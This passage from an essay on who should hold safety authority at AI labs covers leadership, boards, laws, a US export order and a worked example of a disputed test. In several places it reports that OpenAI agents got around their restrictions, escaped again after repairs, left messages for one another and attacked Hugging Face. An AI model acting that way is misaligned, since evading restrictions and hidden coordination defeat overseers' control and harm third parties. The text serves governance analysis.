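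The panel noticed a gap of this kind when it criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between the company's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 people at a girls' school in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei, the company's chief executive, about the strike, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Whether or not the link is real, Amodei cannot have exercised much caution over the military's use of the system if he did not know what that use was.

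### Employees who doubt their own models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described those debates to Axios. According to Mills, many employees at the two companies no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and staff have found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

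These sources also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Similarly, in the surveys of university laboratories and CDC, the people closest to the hazard were the most pessimistic about safety.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. That is correct, and it weakens the case for reserving the strongest models for internal use, one of the options the employees were debating. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. But neither the spokesperson nor OpenAI, in its statement about its new requirements, addressed whether executives and staff disagree about the danger.

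Two dozen anonymous people are not a representative sample of either company, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a reporter. But many of them presumably own shares in their employer and would lose money if it stopped releasing models, so their worry is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Public resignations are consistent with these concerns. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers left both companies within about a week in February 2026 and said why.

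Employees at Anthropic, which is led by a scientist, make much the same complaints as employees at OpenAI, which is not. If scientific leadership reliably made daily practice more cautious, Anthropic's staff should have sounded noticeably calmer. But Anthropic probably hires people who worry more to begin with, which would make employees' opinions a poor way to compare the two companies.

### What the earlier cases can and cannot predict

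AI companies compete for scientific credit, much as researchers did over fission in 1939 and insulin in 1977. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These achievements bring prestige, customers and recruits, so a company can gain a good deal from a model it has officially held back, and deciding not to release one is a smaller sacrifice than it appears.

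Leaders of both companies have also called for a joint slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits for the whole industry, and Amodei published an essay on pacing the most advanced work. Szilard wanted the same kind of agreement, and a joint pause is the right answer to the unilateralist's curse if the others accept it. It is also the easiest form of restraint to recommend, because the company that proposes it loses nothing until its rivals agree.

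OpenAI also closely resembles the earlier scientific groups in assessing its own work. The UCSF group decided how to handle its own breach, Los Alamos judged its own criticality programme, and OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI decided against its commercial interest, while the other two mostly did not decide against their own interests. This one decision is encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many models narrowly passed.

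Investors matter more here than in most of the earlier cases. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news that Hassabis was stepping down, although no product had failed and he was staying at the company. A chief executive who announced a year's pause could expect a much larger fall. Berg had no shareholders when he stopped his experiment, though he risked a student's priority and some of his own reputation.

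Biologists in 1974 mostly knew what experiments their rivals were planning, because they met at conferences and published their methods, so anyone who broke a pause was likely to be found out. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Academic gossip exposed Martin Cline and the UCSF group, and the nearest equivalent for AI companies is probably the employees who spoke to Axios.

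A successful AI model reaches millions of people soon after its release, and any fault in it reaches every customer. A university laboratory works with one dangerous sample at a time, and an accident there usually harms only the people in the room. Having millions of users helps safety because they find problems that a small team of testers would miss, but they find them after the release.

The hazard itself is the hardest part to compare. Unlike the plutonium rods at Los Alamos, which could not act to evade the limit on the workspace, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, and did so again after staff repaired the server. Experience with passive hazards may therefore make people too confident in a safeguard that worked the last time.

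### How little a ranking can prove

If two of five companies were scientist-led and leadership had no effect on safety, those two would still take the top two places in a safety ranking 10% of the time by luck, because ten different pairs could fill those places. Even that result would therefore be weak evidence that scientist-led companies are safer. In a ranking of nine companies, a single scientist-led company would come first by luck 11% of the time.

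The result depends heavily on definitions. The lowest cheating score in the table for each developer is 0.8% for OpenAI, 4.1% for Anthropic, 8.0% for Google and 50.9% for SpaceXAI. If Anthropic and Google count as scientist-led, they rank second and third, while the other two rank first and last, so both pairs have the same average rank. The average score is about 6% for the scientist-led companies and 26% for the others, so the comparison favours the scientist-led companies only if it uses scores instead of ranks.

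Reclassifying one company also changes the result. If OpenAI counts as scientist-led because of the people who do its research, scientist-led companies have the three best scores. If Musk counts as a scientist because he studied physics, and Altman does not, OpenAI is the only company without a scientist in charge, and it has the best score. Using each developer's worst score instead of its best would put Google last.

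A change of leader within one company would be more informative, as it was to some extent at Los Alamos. Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026, but one scientist replaced another under the same corporate boss, and the models would have changed that autumn anyway.

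## Who should hold safety authority at an AI lab

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself. Different people could do those jobs, and some of them could work outside the company. Safety authority consists of five powers:

1. Assessing a risk, which means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
2. Stopping work, whether that is training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it.
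3. Permitting work to resume after a stop.
4. Inspecting systems and records and questioning staff, without relying on what managers choose to show.
5. Requiring the company to disclose problems to the government, the public or the people a model might harm.

Someone can hold one of these powers without the others. The federal safety board that oversees Los Alamos could inspect the plutonium vaults and publish its findings, but it couldn't stop the work.

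### Why restarting matters as much as stopping

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after staff restarted cybersecurity tests. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server, staff resumed the tests on 7 July without the tools that OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning. These details come from Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that had criticized OpenAI's change of corporate structure.

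In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company announced the pause.

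A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the stricter rule that developers must document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. The people who want to continue would then have to show that it is safe, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch the burden of proof was on the engineers who wanted to stop.

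Stopping work should be easier than resuming it, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some time and money, while an unsafe restart may do irreversible harm. In the Navy's reactor programme, for example, many people can halt a test, but only the director can authorize a first start-up.

### What each holder knows and stands to lose

The table compares five possible holders of safety authority. Individual companies differ, so it describes the usual position.

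| Holder | What it knows | What it stands to lose | Whom it answers to | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or chief scientist | The plans, the rivals and, for the scientist, the model | Sales, prestige and a lead over rivals | The board and investors | The board, unless a founder controls the votes |
| Internal safety officer | Test results and colleagues' worries | A job and colleagues' goodwill | Usually the chief executive | Usually the chief executive |
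| Board committee or trust | What managers report, and whatever else it asks for | Reputation, and money if its members own shares | The owners or a stated mission | Depends on the company's charter |
| Outside auditor | What its contract lets it see, and how other clients compare | The next contract | The client | The client |
| Government agency | What the law makes companies disclose, and sometimes secret intelligence | Public trust and political support | Elected officials and the courts | Elected officials |

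The further those with safety authority are from the lab, the less they generally know about the model and the less they have to gain from releasing it. But an intelligence agency may know which attackers are trying to steal a model when the company does not, and an auditor with several clients can notice that one lacks a precaution that others use.

The safety officer has the most awkward position, because she may know as much as anyone about the danger, but the person she needs to overrule can fire her. A company can partly fix this by letting only the board dismiss her. An auditor has a similar problem when the client chooses the auditor, and letting someone else choose could solve it.

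### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

Under the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for risky models and makes a recommendation. The group can't stop a release, because the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make a decision without them.

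OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's position in October 2025, when they let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The committee is part of the board of the non-profit that controls this company, and it can require precautions, including halting a release. According to Fortune (2025), its four members can act on risks ranging from help with weapons to a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

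The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders do not know which models it delayed or why, but two successful requests for a delay are more reassuring than a power that has never been used.

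Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company closely. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that any staff work for it. All the non-profit's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would appoint a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board, and as of September it had not named one. It also had not published what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders could not tell which decisions the committee could veto.

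A committee can only veto decisions it knows about. At the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness said that no board could accept such conduct if the lawyer proved it. Even if the accusation is wrong, part-time directors without staff would have trouble discovering such conduct themselves. The two advocacy groups could not establish whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes.

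Kolter's position also shows that a company can give safety authority to someone who is both a scientist and an outsider. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has no management job at OpenAI. He has commercial ties, since he co-founded Gray Swan, but he doesn't have to meet OpenAI's launch dates.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. A chief scientist understands the models, but in this role he would be checking work he helps to direct.

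The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management. Anthropic designed it so that its members would have no financial interest in the company. In 2023, Anthropic planned for them to elect a majority of the company's board within four years. The Trust appoints its own members, and in 2026 it added Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic).

The Trust has only narrow direct power over a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and some internal ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing the risk with the risk rivals' models already create. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's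 approval for its choice of reviewers (Anthropic). This partly addresses the problem of auditors who depend on their client.

Anthropic's public history of the policy, which runs to May 2026, mentions no release that the officer or the Trust blocked. They may have objected in private, and trustees who elect directors can influence a decision without a formal veto. But Kolter's testimony is some evidence that OpenAI's committee works, and outsiders have nothing comparable for the Trust.

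Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, also dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help. A later revision clarified that Anthropic could still pause if it thought this appropriate.

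Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. But the company could have kept the pause and let someone with no stake in the schedule decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably break. They also suggested a modest alternative of requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

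Sundar Pichai can overrule the scientist who heads Google DeepMind, which provides a check on that scientist's judgement. But Pichai is also responsible for Google's profits, so he is no more independent of the release schedule than the chief executive of another AI lab.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the European Union's AI Act require some of these internal arrangements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under both. In California, OpenAI must publish how it manages catastrophic risks and a report on each covered model, and must tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Its definition of a severe risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

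In Europe, OpenAI follows a code of practice that fills in the details of the AI Act. The company assesses the risks of each covered model, documents why it considers them acceptable, and updates its report if it has reason to think they no longer are. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee this work. Williams and Freund add that California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risks, and that New York's RAISE Act also builds on the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves.

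These laws mainly require disclosure. The company still assesses its own models, and none of the duties that OpenAI lists requires it to get permission before a release. Disclosure can be powerful because it lets critics check a company's reasoning. But a regulator who reads about a bad decision afterwards is in much the same position as the safety board at Los Alamos.

The California law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI can face penalties for breaking the framework it published to satisfy the law, and calls that framework a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. Under the older one, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a critical capability, and would work with outside testers when it thought a release warranted it. Under the newer one, it "may" ask for outside input. OpenAI says the newer document covers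 what the law requires and the older one covers practices that go further. That is reasonable, but it means the law does not enforce the stricter promises.

### The US government's order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release within hours. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

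According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not describe the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

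Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But it said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that the order met none of these conditions.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, ending an 18-day standoff (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

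It is hard to say whether the order made anyone safer. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Anthropic added more safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so there may have been something to fix. Both sides may also have wanted to end the dispute. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified, and other companies can't learn how to avoid a similar one.

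Export controls were also unsuited to one of the main dangers, that a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. They restrict who may use a model, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later had not left OpenAI. An agency that can act only when a foreigner gets access has no obvious way to stop American staff from carrying out a dangerous training run.

### A disputed test a week before release

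Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday. Today a test shows that the model can break into a well-defended network without help, which exceeds the company's danger threshold. The head of research thinks the test is faulty because the network had a weakness that a real network would not have. A rival plans to launch a similar model on Thursday.

The head of research may well be right to doubt that a flagged model is dangerous. If 10 out of 100 models at this stage are dangerous, and the test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, it flags 9 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. Only a third of the flagged models are dangerous in that case.

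Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, and a two-week delay would lose the company 1 unit but give it time to fix any fault. Releasing a dangerous model would lose the company 2 units and everyone else 10. The company's expected loss from releasing is a third of 2, or about 0.7, which is less than the 1 it would lose by waiting. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is a third of 12, or 4, which is much more than the loss from waiting. Even if everyone agrees on the probability of danger, the company does better by releasing a model that society would be better off delaying.

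If the chief executive decides, the testers report to an advisory group, which reports to him by Tuesday. Everyone who knows about the result works for him. OpenAI's rules would give him some reasons for caution. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It may lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model with weaker ones, but only after rigorously confirming this, announcing the change and staying safer than the rival. A launch planned for Thursday would hardly meet these conditions. But he makes the final decision, and other people bear most of the harm if he wrongly releases the model. The board may reverse him after some of that harm has happened. A mistaken delay loses him two weeks of sales, and his investors will certainly object.

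A safety officer with the power to stop a release would probably hear about a worrying test result quickly, because the testers report to her. She can halt the launch, and only the board can overrule her. If she halts it and the model turns out to be safe, she will have annoyed the head of research and given a rival a lead, and she may hesitate next time. If she lets the release go ahead and it does harm, she is the obvious person to blame. A chief scientist who is also the safety officer would have to judge whether his own doubts about the test were justified.

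A board committee hears about the test only if managers tell it, so the company needs a rule that any result above the threshold goes to the committee automatically. The committee's part-time members then have a few days to read two conflicting memos. They would probably ask for more data, which delays the release even if neither side has persuaded them. They lose little if the delay is a mistake, but mistakenly approving the release would hurt their reputations, though probably less than the chief executive's.

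A government agency would need a law that makes companies report such a result before release. Without one, it might learn of the danger from the news or from a rival with a stake in its decision. The agency is the only one of the four that could hold the rival to the same standard, which would remove most of the pressure to launch by Thursday. If it blocks a safe model, customers lose access to something useful, as may have happened in June. If it clears a dangerous one, the company can cite the clearance in its defence. Officials who expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay may be too slow.

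A second test would help under any of these arrangements. If an equally accurate test clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from one in three to about 6% and the expected loss to everybody falls to about 0.7, so the release should go ahead. If the second test also flags the model, the chance rises to 69%. These figures hold only if the two tests make independent errors, so the second test should not share the weakness that the head of research complained about. The rival's launch makes a company reluctant to spend a week on another test, so the person who decides whether to wait should not be responsible for beating the rival.

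### The case for leaving the decision with scientists

When a model fails a safety test, the company's scientists know what the test measured and how the model behaved in hundreds of other tests. An outsider who sees only the failed result can't easily tell whether an objection to it is sensible or an excuse.

They can also act quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in one weekend. A committee that had to call a meeting or an agency that had to send a letter would have acted far too late.

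Staff may also be more willing to obey a scientist than a safety officer, since university researchers often saw safety officers as intruders. Researchers at an AI company can leave for a rival, so the company might lose its best people if they think an order to stop work is foolish.

Each of these arguments is weaker in practice. OpenAI's staff noticed in May that agents were leaving messages for one another but did not understand what this meant. The company took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. Expertise gave OpenAI's scientists a better chance of spotting the problem, but they still missed it. A scientist leads Anthropic, yet some of its employees distrust its executives on safety, so scientific training evidently does not guarantee a leader's credibility with staff.

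Speed matters when someone has to stop an AI agent that is attacking another company. It matters little for a release, which can nearly always wait a week, and not at all for a restart. A company could therefore let any senior researcher stop an experiment immediately, but require someone else's approval to restart it.

### The case for outsiders

Outsiders who don't profit from a release have less reason to look for faults in a test when its results are unwelcome. They also have a better claim to decide for the public. Amodei said that nobody had elected him or Altman. A government at least acts under a law that elected representatives passed, and citizens can vote against the people who apply it badly.

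The companies partly agree. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. A careful company can gain from such a system, because rules that bind its rivals keep it from losing ground to them, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

A serious practical objection to giving outsiders safety authority is that they lack expertise. The government programme that inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens struggled to fill its inspectors' posts, and AI companies can pay far more than a government for the same skills. But Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test the leading models. An agency can also have fewer staff than a company's research division, since it only needs enough people to design a few good tests and recognize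 a bad argument.

Overseers may also gradually come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. An auditor may go easy on a client that pays well, and an inspector may hope for a job at the company she inspects. Rules about who chooses auditors and how soon inspectors may join the industry would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of experts. The problem is usually worse for internal bodies, since their members already work for the company.

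The risk of overreach is harder to dismiss after June 2026. An official who can stop a release without giving reasons can use the power to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. The usual remedies are published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal to a court. These would slow the agency in a real emergency, so it might be allowed to impose a short halt immediately, which would lapse unless it published its evidence within, say, ten days.

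### Judging a risk and accepting it for others

In the example, the company and society agree that the model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. That estimate is a scientific judgement, and the people who built the model and the test are well placed to improve it. Whether that risk is acceptable, however, depends on how much the benefits are worth, who gets them and who would suffer. Scientists have no special knowledge of what risks other people are willing to accept.

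It is easy to confuse how much risk remains with whether that risk is acceptable. In September 2026, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Yet under OpenAI's framework, he or his delegate accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards. He has to accept some, because no test can show that the risk is zero. When a chief executive calls the remaining risk acceptable, he is both reporting a finding and making a choice for people outside the company.

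A company can fairly accept risks to its own money. Its employees can accept some risks to themselves if they know about them and can refuse. Elected governments should set the threshold for dangers to the public, much as they set limits on pollution, and scientists should estimate whether a model crosses it. Experts would still have a large influence, because officials would rely on them to say what a threshold means in practice. But the public could see the threshold and argue about it before any company's launch date depended on it.

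The rest of the five powers could then go to different people. The company's scientists would make the first assessment. For the most dangerous models, an outside body that the company does not choose would check that assessment. That body would need the right to inspect internal systems without an invitation, a right that METR and Redwood Research did not have when they studied OpenAI's agents. The law would require prompt disclosure of incidents, first to the people at risk and then to the public.

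Several people and bodies should each be able to stop work, including senior researchers, the safety officer, the board committee and the government. More vetoes mean more false alarms. If five people or bodies each mistakenly stop 5% of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of safe releases get stopped. But if a quick review cleared nine out of ten of these within a week, only about 2% of safe releases would be delayed longer.

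Whoever runs that review needs to have technical knowledge and must not be responsible for the schedule. A board committee could do it for most models if it had its own staff and its members did not also sit on the board of the company they oversee. For a model that might endanger large numbers of people, a public body should give final permission, because neither directors nor a chief executive can consent on behalf of strangers. That body would have to publish its reasons, which the US government did not do when it stopped Fable 5 or when it let Anthropic bring the model back.
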